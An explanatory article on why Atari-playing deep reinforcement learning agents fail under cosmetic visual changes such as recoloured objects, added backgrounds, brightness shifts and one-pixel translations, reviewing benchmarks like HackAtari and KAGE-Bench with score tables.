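# Brittleness of Atari-trained agents to cosmetic visual changes

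## What does an Atari agent see, and which changes are only cosmetic?

Deep reinforcement learning methods train neural networks by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Researchers call the trained program an agent and its rule for choosing actions based on its inputs a policy. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, have been the field's standard test since the early 2010s, and many agents now outscore people on them using only the screen image. These agents often lose most of that skill when someone changes the colors, swaps the background or redraws a character, even though the game otherwise works the same way.

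Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wrapped an open-source emulator of the Atari console so that any game becomes a learning problem of the same form. The agent gets a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, drawn from a palette of 128 colors. It picks one of 18 joystick actions, and its reward is usually the change in the score. The ALE suits this research partly because the games vary so much, and partly because commercial developers wrote them for human players, not to help or hinder a neural network, which keeps them free of what *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) calls experimenter's bias. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), who rewrote the games for modern hardware in *JAXtari*, still count the ALE as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

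### Learning from the score alone

Breakout and Pong serve as examples here. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of colored bricks, scoring points as the bricks vanish. In Pong, two paddles, one controlled by the console, hit a ball back and forth.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in recent screens and puts out one number for each available action, Q(s, a), an estimate of the future score if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest number, apart from a share of random moves that keep it exploring. To train the network, the algorithm waits one step and forms a better-informed target: the reward r that actually arrived, plus the network's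 own best estimate for the next situation s′, shrunk by a discount factor γ. It nudges the weights to reduce the squared gap

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

and repeats this over millions of remembered steps, drawn at random from a store of recent play.

A policy-gradient agent outputs a probability for each action directly, rather than choosing actions by their estimated scores. After a period of play, the training rule raises the probability of actions that preceded better-than-expected scores and lowers the probability of the others. The simplest version is called REINFORCE. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy used it to beat Atari Pong with a network that had a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. A3C, A2C, PPO and IMPALA are more complex methods of the same kind. They gather experience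 from many copies of the game at once and train a second output to estimate the expected score. PPO also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

Neither kind of training has a term for a ball, a paddle or a brick. Mnih and colleagues gave their network no game-specific information and no access to the emulator's internal state. The network learns to respond to whatever pixel patterns help predict or raise the score.

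### From the color frame to the network's input

The emulator produces a frame of 210 × 160 pixels with three color values each, or 100,800 numbers in all. A person watching the game sees the full frame, but the usual pipeline discards most of these numbers before passing the frame to the network.

The pipeline first converts the frame to gray, which leaves one brightness value per pixel, or 33,600 numbers. Then it shrinks the frame. Mnih and colleagues scaled it to 110 × 84 and then cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covered the playing area, because their graphics-card code accepted only square images. Later pipelines mostly skip the crop and squeeze the whole frame into 84 × 84, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did for the agents they trained themselves in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). That leaves 7,056 numbers, and a ball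 two pixels wide shrinks to about one pixel.

The last step stacks the four most recent frames into one input of 84 × 84 × 4. In Breakout, for example, a single frame shows where the ball is, but the agent needs more than one to tell where it is heading. The stacked frames are normally four game frames apart, because the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between.

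Swapping light and dark can delete a fast-moving object from an agent's input, even though the change looks harmless to a person. This can happen with the standard preprocessing code from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE. The code merges the last two frames of each group of four by keeping the larger value at every pixel, so that objects some games draw only on alternate frames don't flicker out of the input. A bright ball on a dark background survives the merge, though slightly smeared, but a dark ball on a bright background keeps only the pixels that were dark in both frames, so it disappears if its positions in the two frames don't overlap.

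### What happens to a color when it turns gray

The common conversion, which the image-processing library OpenCV documents on its page OpenCV's *Color conversions*, is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The grayscale conversion weights green about five times as heavily as blue, roughly matching the human eye's sensitivity. Many quite different colors become the same gray.

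In Pong, with the ALE's default palette, the background is brown, with red, green and blue values of (144, 72, 17), and the agent's paddle is green, (92, 186, 92). The paddle's gray value is 0.299 × 92 + 0.587 × 186 + 0.114 × 92 = 27.5 + 109.2 + 10.5, or about 147. The paddle could be repainted in either of two other colors that the console can produce, both found among the bricks in Breakout.

| Color | Red, green, blue | Gray value | Distance from background |
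|---|---|---|---|
| Brown background | 144, 72, 17 | 87 | – |
| Green paddle (original) | 92, 186, 92 | 147 | 60 |
| Yellow paddle | 162, 162, 42 | 148 | 61 |
| Blue paddle | 66, 72, 200 | 85 | 2 |

Anyone would notice the switch from green to yellow, but in gray it moves the paddle by a single level out of 255, and the network's input hardly changes. The blue paddle is just as plain to a person, vivid blue on brown. In gray it sits two levels from the background, and the paddle has all but vanished. (The exact numbers depend on the emulator. The console put out a television signal, and jetsetilly, in *The NTSC Colour Problem*, likens the differences between emulator palettes to turning the familiar controls on a television.)

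Recoloring can affect even an agent that receives only gray frames. The size of a change depends on how much the frames differ after preprocessing, which can't be judged reliably by eye. Some agents don't use gray frames at all. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the ALE also offers full color and the console's 128 bytes of memory as inputs, and the yellow paddle would show up immediately in the input of an agent trained on color.

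### Cosmetic changes, edited states and changed rules

To separate the picture from the game, let s be the latent state, which consists of the facts that determine how play proceeds, such as the ball's position and speed and which bricks remain. The rules consist of a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and a reward function R, which gives the points. A drawing function f then produces the screen, o = f(s). *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction between the positions of the game's entities and the rendered pixels, which are their observable effects.

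A cosmetic change replaces the drawing function f with another, f′, and leaves the states, the actions, T and R unchanged. The new screen must also contain all the information in the old one, which rules out an f′ that paints everything black. Formally, some function g must recover the old screen from the new, so that g(f′(s)) = f(s) for every state s. Any policy π that worked on the old screens can then be used on the new ones by converting each screen with g and applying π to the result. This produces the same actions and the same score, so the best achievable score cannot fall. If an agent does worse after a cosmetic change, the reason is not that the game became harder to play.

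The gray conversion complicates this a little, because the network receives p(f′(s)) rather than f′(s), where p is the whole pipeline. The blue paddle meets the condition on the color screen, where swapping blue for green undoes the change. After p, it barely meets the condition, because a margin of only two gray levels remains. An agent that fails there may have a sensible policy but receive a poor image. An experimenter who wants to test the policy should look at the 84 × 84 gray image before drawing conclusions from the color one.

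In Breakout, painting the multicolored rows of bricks a single color is a cosmetic change, because the ball still bounces the same way and the bricks are worth the same points.

A state intervention edits the state s itself without changing the rules or how the game is drawn. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so that an experimenter could pause the game, change its state and resume it, for instance with one brick left or with the ball launched at an unusual angle. The resulting situation is new, but every pixel is drawn in the usual way. Witty and colleagues distinguish edits that add or remove an entity from edits that change a property of an existing one. They are particularly interested in states that are valid under the rules but that no sequence of moves from the normal start could reach.

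Adding gravity to Breakout would change the rules by making the ball's path curve downward. Foley and colleagues note that the game has no gravity, so a ball sent off exactly horizontally bounces between the side walls forever. Gravity would change the transition function T, and even a flawless Breakout player would have to learn a new way to intercept the ball. Witty and colleagues argue that changes to the transition function are better described as transfer learning, the reuse of old skill on a new task, than as a test of whether the agent has generalized.

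These categories can overlap. If the game checks for collisions against the drawn shape, widening the paddle sprite also lets the paddle catch more balls, which changes T as well as f. The larger test collections also mix the categories. Both JAXtari and HackAtari, the suite of altered games that Blüml and colleagues used, contain recolored screens as well as variations that freeze enemies or change how objects move. Measuring how agents handle cosmetic changes therefore requires results for individual variations rather than an average over either suite.

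### Why the ordinary test cannot reveal the problem

Bellemare and colleagues warned that training and testing on the same data can grossly overestimate performance, so they tuned each algorithm on a few games and then tested it on others. This guards against algorithms that suit only the games they were designed on, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent has overfit to its own game. For each new game, the algorithm trains a new agent and tests it on that same game, with the same visuals.

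Two Breakout policies can earn the same score while relying on different cues. One moves the paddle toward the place where the ball will come down. The other responds to a spot of one particular gray value against pure black, at the particular pixels where such spots appeared in training. On the original screen the ball is always a spot of that gray against black, so both policies take the same actions, and more games on that screen can't distinguish them. The second policy relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts good actions in training but is not what the task depends on. Training does little to favor the first policy. The Breakout paddle never changes color during training, even though Blüml and colleagues' standard agents trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

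Witty and colleagues use the term *repetition* for good performance in the situations an agent normally encounters, and rank it as the weakest form of generalization. Foley and colleagues note, however, that fitting the training environment closely is reasonable if the agent will only ever run there. It becomes a problem when someone takes the agent's score as evidence that it understands the game.

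### The zero-shot test and how to score it

In a zero-shot test, experimenters train the agent only on the original game, freeze its weights, and run it on the altered game. Scores vary between episodes, so they average over many. Blüml and colleagues used 30 episodes for each agent and game version. Their emulator randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time so that runs could differ.

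Raw scores do not compare well across games, since a good result is 21 points in Pong and many thousands elsewhere. Blüml and colleagues therefore report a performance change, PC, which first subtracts what an agent pressing buttons at random would earn:

$$PC = \frac{(\text{altered} - \text{random on altered}) - (\text{original} - \text{random on original})}{|\text{original} - \text{random on original}|}$$

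Suppose random play earns 10 points on both versions of a game, and the trained agent earns 100 on the original and 19 on the altered version. The agent's lead over random play shrinks from 90 points to 9, so PC = (9 − 90) / 90 = −90%. Comparing the raw scores would give −81%, because both include the 10 points that require no skill. A PC of zero means no change, and −100% means the agent plays no better than random. PC falls below −100% when the agent does worse than random play and rises above zero when the alteration helps.

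Subtracting a separate random-play score for each version matters when an edit makes points easier or harder to earn. A purely cosmetic change should leave that score the same, apart from sampling noise, because a random player never uses the picture. Comparing the two random scores is therefore an easy way to check an edit. If they clearly differ, something other than the drawing has changed.

PC is unstable when a trained agent barely beats random play on the original game, because its denominator is then small. If the agent leads by only 2 points, a one-point fluctuation shifts PC by 50 percentage points. PC also doesn't measure how good an agent is in absolute terms. For that, Atari researchers use a different scale, the one in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, where random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%. An agent that falls from 400% to 120% on that scale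 still outscores the tester, but its PC is −70%, assuming random play earns the same on both versions.

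## What happens when the background or the whole picture is altered?

A small change to the background can ruin a trained Breakout agent's performance. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on the ordinary game until it scored 302 points, then froze its weights. When they drew a single brick-sized rectangle on the background, the agent's score fell to 3.

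### Shapes added to the Breakout screen

Gamrian and Goldberg trained an A3C agent for 43 million frames. Its network received one single-channel frame of 80 × 80 pixels at a time, rather than the usual four stacked frames, so it had to work out the ball's direction using an LSTM, a memory layer that carries information from one step to the next. They then ran the agent, without further training, on four altered versions of the game, all with the original rules.

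| Version | What changes on the screen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 302 |
| Constant rectangle | A brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place | 3 |
| Moving square | A square that changes place every 1,000 steps, among three positions | 0 |
| Green lines | Green lines of different sizes in the background | 2 |
| Diagonals | Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 |

The agent's score fell by at least 99% on each version. Each score comes from a single test game, so there are no error bars and the difference between 3 and 0 is not meaningful. Luck is still a poor explanation for a drop from 302 to almost nothing on all four versions. A score of 0 also doesn't show what the agent was doing, since it may have chased the square or stood still.

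Gamrian and Goldberg mention that the green lines hide parts of the ball in some frames, so this change removes information from the screen and is not purely cosmetic. They report no such problem for the other three versions, where the agent failed just as badly, so the main result doesn't depend on the lines.

Gamrian and Goldberg conclude that the network "does not necessarily learn the game's concepts". The scores support a narrower claim, that the agent can't apply what it learned once a strange shape is on the screen. The skill was still in the weights, since the same frozen agent scored 300 or more when a second network redrew each altered screen in the original style.

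Gamrian and Goldberg also tested scenery drawn by a game's own designers. In Road Fighter, a car-racing game for the Nintendo console, an A2C agent with the usual four frames of 84 × 84 pixels learned to score over 10,000 points on the first level after more than 100 million frames. It scored 0 on levels 2, 3 and 4. The levels share their rules and differ mostly in appearance, but the road is very narrow on level 3 and turns suddenly on level 4. Gamrian and Goldberg think even a person might need more practice to handle these changes, so some loss was to be expected. Because the later levels add new driving problems as well as new scenery, the Breakout versions are cleaner evidence of the effect of visual changes.

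### Agents that train in front of a video

An agent that has only seen black backgrounds has had no reason to learn to ignore the background. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with video backgrounds from the start. They took 16 Atari games, mainly ones with black backgrounds, and replaced every purely black pixel with the matching pixel from a video of driving cars. The clips played in order, so the background moved like a real street scene. The researchers trained agents with PPO, A2C, DQN and ACKTR, a method related to A2C that calculates its update steps more carefully.

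Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with video backgrounds throughout and drew the test clips from the same pool of 840, so their experiment does not show how a trained agent copes with a background it has never seen. A low score means that the agent never learned to play well in front of a video, whereas in Gamrian and Goldberg's rectangle test it means that an agent that could already play lost its skill when the screen changed.

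Even with that preparation, many agents did badly. In some games the policy failed completely, while in others the score dropped only slightly. To test whether any unpredictable background would have this effect, Zhang and colleagues also filled the black areas of four games with random noise that changed from frame to frame. Agents did best on black, worse with noise and worst with video, but the gaps varied a lot. In Amidar, a maze game, PPO and ACKTR scored nearly as well with noise as on black, but far lower with video. In Beamrider, a space shooter, every algorithm failed with both noise and video.

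One plausible reason for the difference in Amidar is that noise has no shapes. A filter that sums over a patch of pixels mostly averages noise away, whereas a passing car has edges and moves, much as a game character does. Part of the difficulty may also come from lost information. Zhang and colleagues left the game's objects untouched in the color frame, but the network received gray frames, in which a pale car can hide a pale ball.

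A small drop isn't necessarily good news either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the agents that barely suffered were playing a fixed routine and paying little attention to the screen. They found a clear case of this outside Atari, in the simulated walking and hopping robots of the MuJoCo physics engine. There, PPO and A2C learned equally good policies when pure noise replaced the entire image. Such an agent would pass any cosmetic test, because it never uses the picture. (The comparison between algorithms deserves less weight. Two public implementations of the same methods gave very different scores on some games.)

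### Brightness, blur and a shift of one pixel

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, left the games alone and altered the whole image on its way to the agent. The agents were Double DQNs, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate future scores, and they had trained on ordinary screens. Korkmaz measured the damage as an impact:

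$$I = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{altered score}}{\text{original score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the agent got the lowest score the game allows. Because the baseline is that minimum rather than random play, these figures don't convert directly into the performance change PC. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Change to the picture | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | Riverraid | Time Pilot |
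|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 | 0.913 | 1.0 | 0.951 | 0.663 |
| Blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.99 | 0.942 | 0.581 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.0 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.578 |
| Change of perspective | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.624 |

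In three of the five games, nearly every change eliminated most of the score. The averages for James Bond and Time Pilot are much less certain, with standard errors as high as 0.27, so the ranking of the changes in those two columns isn't reliable.

Not all of these changes are cosmetic, and the doubtful ones can be identified from their settings. For brightness and contrast, Korkmaz multiplied every pixel value by α and added β. In Pong, where α was 1.7 and β was 40, this raises the default screen's gray background from 87 to 188. The paddle would go from 147 to 290, but an image format with a maximum of 255 caps it at 255. The paddle then differs from the background by 67 levels instead of 60, which makes it slightly easier to see. The agent still lost every point in all ten runs.

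In Riverraid, by contrast, α was 2.4 and β was −275, which pushes every value below about 115 under zero. If the software cuts those values off at zero, the darker parts of the picture all become solid black, and no policy could recover what was there. The blur can also remove information. It replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighborhood, which in Pong was a 3 × 3 pixel square. On an 84 × 84 frame, this can erase a ball about one pixel wide, because most of the pixels around it belong to the background.

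The shift is the fairest test of the six because moving the picture by a pixel or two loses only a thin strip at the edge, and the ball, the paddle and the walls keep their positions relative to one another. In James Bond, a shift of one pixel in one direction produced an impact of 0.865. In Pong, the agent lost every point after a shift of two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other. The rotations are hardly larger. Turning an 84-pixel frame by 1.4 degrees, as Korkmaz did in Bank Heist, moves the middle of each edge by about one pixel.

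The design of the network may explain part of this. The common Atari network, which Zhang and colleagues print in their appendix, is convolutional. It applies the same small filters all over the image, which should help with shifts. But the first filters move in steps of four pixels and the next in steps of two, so only a shift by a multiple of eight pixels would reproduce the same filter outputs in a new place. A later layer has separate weights for each of the 7 × 7 remaining positions. A one-pixel shift therefore changes numbers throughout the network, and training on a screen that never moves doesn't train it to respond to the old and new numbers in the same way.

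### How these changes differ from noise computed to fool the network

Researchers had known for years that tiny, carefully chosen changes to pixels can make a neural network fail. They call these changes adversarial perturbations. Korkmaz used a well-known method by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the altered frame ŝ closest to the real frame s that makes the agent choose a different action:

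$$\min_{\hat{s}} \|\hat{s} - s\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a Q(s,a) \neq \arg\max_a Q(\hat{s},a)$$

The search needs access to the network because it uses how the estimated scores Q respond to each pixel. It also has to run again for each frame, in real time, and the result looks like faint static that no camera or television would produce by accident. A change in brightness needs only two numbers, α and β, which stay fixed for the whole game and can be chosen without access to the weights, the training method or the frames.

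Despite its advantages, the computed noise did no more damage overall than changes to brightness and contrast. Its impact was 0.982 in Bank Heist, 0.451 in James Bond, 0.995 in Pong, 0.928 in Riverraid and 0.567 in Time Pilot. Brightness and contrast did more harm in four of the five games, although Korkmaz had picked the settings α and β for each game, and the differences are mostly within the margin of error. Korkmaz concludes that directions in which a small step ruins the policy are common, and that an attacker can find one without access to the network's internals.

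Korkmaz also argues that the ordinary changes are harder to notice than the computed noise. The evidence comes from LPIPS, a similarity measure that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and tends to agree with human judgment. By this measure, the brightness change was smaller than the noise in all five games, but blur was larger in Bank Heist and Time Pilot, so the argument doesn't hold for every change. A person would also very likely notice that Riverraid's contrast had more than doubled.

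*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test in which researchers added increasing amounts of untargeted random noise to the input of agents from several training methods. With some caveats, agents that represent their policy directly were more robust to the noise than those that, like DQN, choose actions by estimated score.

### Does training against computed noise help?

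Korkmaz tested two adversarial training methods, which are meant to make agents immune to small pixel changes. SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training whenever a small change to the frame could make another action score higher than the preferred one. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on each action's estimated score under such changes and penalizes overlap between different actions' ranges.

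Korkmaz reports that agents from both methods are *less* robust to ordinary changes than agents without any such training, but the numbers are more mixed. With the settings from the table above, almost every agent collapsed in Bank Heist and Pong, whatever its training. The main exception was blur in Bank Heist, which had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary agent but only 0.003 on the adversarially trained SA-DDQN agent. In Pong, blur also hurt both adversarially trained agents somewhat less than the ordinary one.

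The evidence against adversarial training comes from a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel, at most 8% of the full range, hardly affected the ordinary agent but made the adversarially trained agents fail almost completely. This comparison is more informative than the first, which used a setting that broke every agent and so couldn't show which were more robust.

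Korkmaz's explanation is that computed noise adds fine grain while brightness and contrast alter broad areas, so training against grain may leave a network more exposed to other changes. The blur result in Bank Heist fits this idea, since blur also acts on fine detail. Compression artifacts also affect fine detail, but SA-DDQN gained little there, with an impact of 0.960 against 0.984. A simpler explanation is that the methods only guard against changes up to a small limit per pixel, which a uniform brightening soon exceeds. That explains why they fail to protect an agent, but not why the agent does worse than one with no protection.

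### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most tightly controlled recent experiment is *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simple platform game built for the purpose. A character runs and jumps to the right, and each aspect of the drawing can be changed on its own. The researchers trained PPO agents on one look and tested them on another, with ten agents for each of 34 pairs of looks. The network received a single color frame of 128 × 128 pixels, and an agent succeeded if it covered nearly the whole course.

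| Look in training | Look in the test | Loss in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black background | Random noise | 98.9% |
| Black background | Plain purple | 92.2% |
| Black background | 128 different images | 93.3% |
| One image | Another image | 9.6% |
| No filter | Changed brightness | 95.6% |
| No filter | Changed contrast | 91.5% |
| No filter | Hues rotated by 180 degrees | 98.8% |
| No filter | Coarser pixels | 34.3% |

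If anything, these figures overstate how well the agents did, because Cherepanov and colleagues counted each agent's best result at any point in training. They also chose the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent, keeping some severe cases and some mild ones, so averages over the benchmark are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

Changing the background from black to plain purple did almost ten times as much harm as changing it from one image to another. Perhaps an agent that trains on a black background learns that anything not black is an object. That rule would fail across the whole screen when the background turns purple. An agent that trains in front of an image can't use that rule. If this guess is right, the plain backgrounds of games like Breakout and Pong are close to the worst case for this kind of brittleness.

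Cherepanov and colleagues also recorded how far the agents got. With filters over the picture, the average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11, but the distance covered fell by only 11.7%. The agents kept running but usually failed to finish. A program that always holds right and jump, without looking at the screen, has a success rate of 0.59, well above the agents' rate with filters, though it incurs heavy penalties for jumping.

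Some changes to the scenery in Atari games are harmless. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) recolored the score display and the wall above the bricks in Breakout. They tested ten agents from each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (which predicts a distribution of possible future scores, whereas DQN predicts their average). The change had no measurable effect on any of them. Recoloring the bricks, which altered about as many pixels, ruined the DQN and QR-DQN agents.

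The amount of change on the screen does not reliably predict how much an agent's performance drops. The added objects in KAGE-Bench also show this. Seven extra shapes that matched the agent's own character cut the success rate by 92.0%, while a crowd of other characters from 27 different designs did not reduce it when the agent's character was a skeleton. Gamrian and Goldberg's rectangle was the size of a brick, which may have made it harder to ignore than a recolored wall at the edge of the screen.

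Delfosse and colleagues found that most alterations to 15 of their remade Atari games lowered the scores of PPO agents, though that result mixes visual changes with rule changes. Their claim that a trained agent can't be moved directly from the ALE to their version of the same game is more relevant here. They say small differences in implementation or random numbers are enough to prevent it, but they give this as a reason for their design rather than as a measured result.

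### Why the score alone cannot locate the fault

Cherepanov and colleagues prove a result that applies to all the purely cosmetic tests above. Take an agent with policy π that reacts only to the current input. In state s it chooses action a with probability π(a | f(s)), which becomes π(a | f′(s)) when f′ replaces the drawing function f. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the frozen agent in the altered game earns exactly what a *different* policy, π(a | f′(s)), would earn in the original game. (An agent with a memory layer, like Gamrian and Goldberg's, needs a version of the argument that covers its whole history of inputs.)

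The entire loss must therefore come from the agent choosing different actions in the same situations. This doesn't show what went wrong inside the network, because different failures all give a score near zero. A Breakout agent might lose track of the ball, mistake a new rectangle for a brick, or identify everything correctly and still choose the wrong action because one unfamiliar value disrupted the final layer. The cause is especially hard to trace when the whole picture is altered, because the ball, paddle, bricks and background all change at once.

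## What happens when the game's own objects are recolored or redrawn?

Changing one object at a time shows more clearly what an agent depends on, because the rest of the screen stays the same. In Breakout, the paddle and ball cover about 70 of the screen's 33,600 pixels. When Blüml and colleagues recolored only these two objects, their PPO agents' score fell from 391 to 4. When they painted the whole brick wall red, which covers about 5,000 pixels, the same agents scored 413.

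### How HackAtari repaints a closed game

The original code of Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't simply edit it to change a color. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead edits the console's memory while the game runs. Each of the 128 bytes in memory holds a number from 0 to 255, which may represent a position, a speed or a color. Earlier projects had worked out what many of these bytes mean. HackAtari overwrites the relevant ones, and the game's own program draws the result.

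In Freeway, for example, the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the ten cars, and writing a 0 into each turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, so writing the same number into all of them changes the gameplay by making the cars drive side by side.

Some edits don't last because the game overwrites them. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in memory cells 21 and 50 but recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only an edit to cell 21 has any effect. Most HackAtari variants repeat their edits at every step for a similar reason. Others, such as a new maze layout, need an edit only when a game starts.

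HackAtari can't draw new characters by editing a game's working memory, because the characters' shapes are stored on the cartridge. It can show a different character only if the cartridge already contains it. Colors are easier to change because HackAtari can also replace pixel values in the finished picture. Replacing pixels works for any game but is slow, so Delfosse and colleagues recommend it for testing agents and not for training them.

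The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 the suite had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

### Six kinds of agent, nine visual changes

Blüml and colleagues ran zero-shot tests on 32 variants of 17 games. Besides DQN, PPO and IMPALA, they tested three relatives of DQN. C51 predicts the whole distribution of possible future scores, i-DQN learns a chain of estimates where each is the training target for the next, and MDQN alters the reward slightly to make training more stable. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others already trained.

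Each result combines ten episodes from each of three random seeds. Blüml and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, so a few lucky games can't distort the result.

Most of the 32 variants change the gameplay, such as by freezing the opponent in Pong or shifting the shields in Space Invaders. The nine variants below change only, or almost only, the game's appearance. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then the score on the altered one.

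| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 | 1.3 → 0.9 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
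| Riverraid, new colors | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 | 1,534 → 1,476 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 | 1,481 → 160 | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 867 → 480 | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | 666 → 70 | 1,481 → 708 | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 63,181 → 58,931 | 675 → 656 |
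| Star Gunner, mountains frozen | 59,269 → 46,950 | 29,288 → 19,562 | 166,881 → 159,169 | 55,411 → 53,965 | 63,181 → 61,769 | 675 → 706 |

C51 agents were available for only some of these games. Their scores fell from 77 to −7 in Boxing, from 41 to 2 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, and from 32 to 18 in Freeway with black cars.

### Do these changes leave the game alone?

The random-play scores are a first check on whether the rules stayed the same. In Riverraid, where the player flies a jet up a river without hitting the banks, random play earns 1,534 points in the original colors and 1,476 in the new ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents given object positions instead of pixels also keep nearly all of their score on the recolored version.

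It is less clear what the Riverraid variant recolors. Blüml and colleagues say in their appendix that it changes the player's color, but the command's name refers to the color of the game, and they give the same description for a separate command that recolors objects.

In Boxing, Breakout, Freeway and Amidar, random play earns so few points that its scores couldn't reveal a modest change in the rules. For the first three, the way the edit works is better evidence that the rules are unchanged. The HackAtari documentation lists the Boxing and Breakout commands as setting a color, and the Freeway edit writes only to the cells that hold the cars' colors. The console's video chip also detects collisions from the shapes it draws, whatever their color, so a black car hits the chicken exactly when a yellow one would.

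That argument doesn't apply to Amidar, where the edits swap one character for another. The new character may have a different outline, and the byte that selects it may also control something else. The characters also come from the game itself, so an agent that got far enough in training may have seen them before. The Amidar results are therefore weaker evidence than the results from recoloring.

The mountains in Star Gunner, a space shooter, are scenery, but they normally change as the player moves. Removing them takes away a possible clue to the ship's motion, so the change isn't quite cosmetic in the strict sense. Freezing them removes the same clue but leaves them on the screen. The i-DQN agents scored almost as well as before with frozen mountains but lost 83% of their lead over random play when the mountains were removed. The drop apparently came from the mountains' absence rather than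 the loss of the motion clue.

The Asterix variant isn't purely cosmetic, because it changes the scoring as well as the picture. The player collects objects as Obelix instead of his friend, the comic-book hero Asterix. Random play earns 2,063 points in this version, up from 219 in the original, so points must have become easier to get. IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, while DQN's fell from 10,212 to 3,812. Random play would earn most of DQN's remaining score. DQN's lead over random play shrank from about 9,990 points to 1,750, a performance change of −82%. With the scoring changed, these results are weak evidence of how agents handle a new picture.

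### The player's own character matters most

Agents lost the most performance when the changes affected objects they have to follow from moment to moment. When the boxer was red, every kind of agent did slightly worse than random play. When the paddle and ball were red, every kind except IMPALA lost at least 95% of its lead over random play. When the player's character changed in Amidar, four of the five kinds of agent tested lost between 74% and 92% of their lead.

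Changes to scenery usually did much less harm. The red bricks clearly affected only i-DQN. For the other agents in the table, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. PPO's average score in Star Gunner fell by almost half when the mountains were removed, but its scores in that game vary so much that the intervals still overlap and the drop could be chance.

The bricks in Breakout are the player's targets, but an agent can do well without looking at them closely. If it always returns the ball, the ball will eventually hit the remaining bricks. Studies disagree on the effect of recoloring the bricks. Beylier and colleagues found that it ruined the performance of their own DQN agents, while the DQN agents in HackAtari scored slightly higher than before.

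Freeway falls in between. The cars are obstacles, and the agents lost between 15% and 63% of their scores when the cars turned black. Those losses may understate how badly the agents handled the change, because a collision only knocks the chicken back, and an agent that keeps moving forward will still score regularly without dodging anything. Random play scores nothing because its steps forward and backward cancel out. A score of 25 points could come from avoiding the black cars or just from moving forward.

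Riverraid doesn't fit neatly into this pattern because it isn't clear how much of the picture changed. If the new colors include the water and the banks, they affect scenery that can also kill the player. All five kinds of agent scored less than half of what random play earned on the recolored game, perhaps because they steered into something they mistook for open water.

### Do some training methods cope better?

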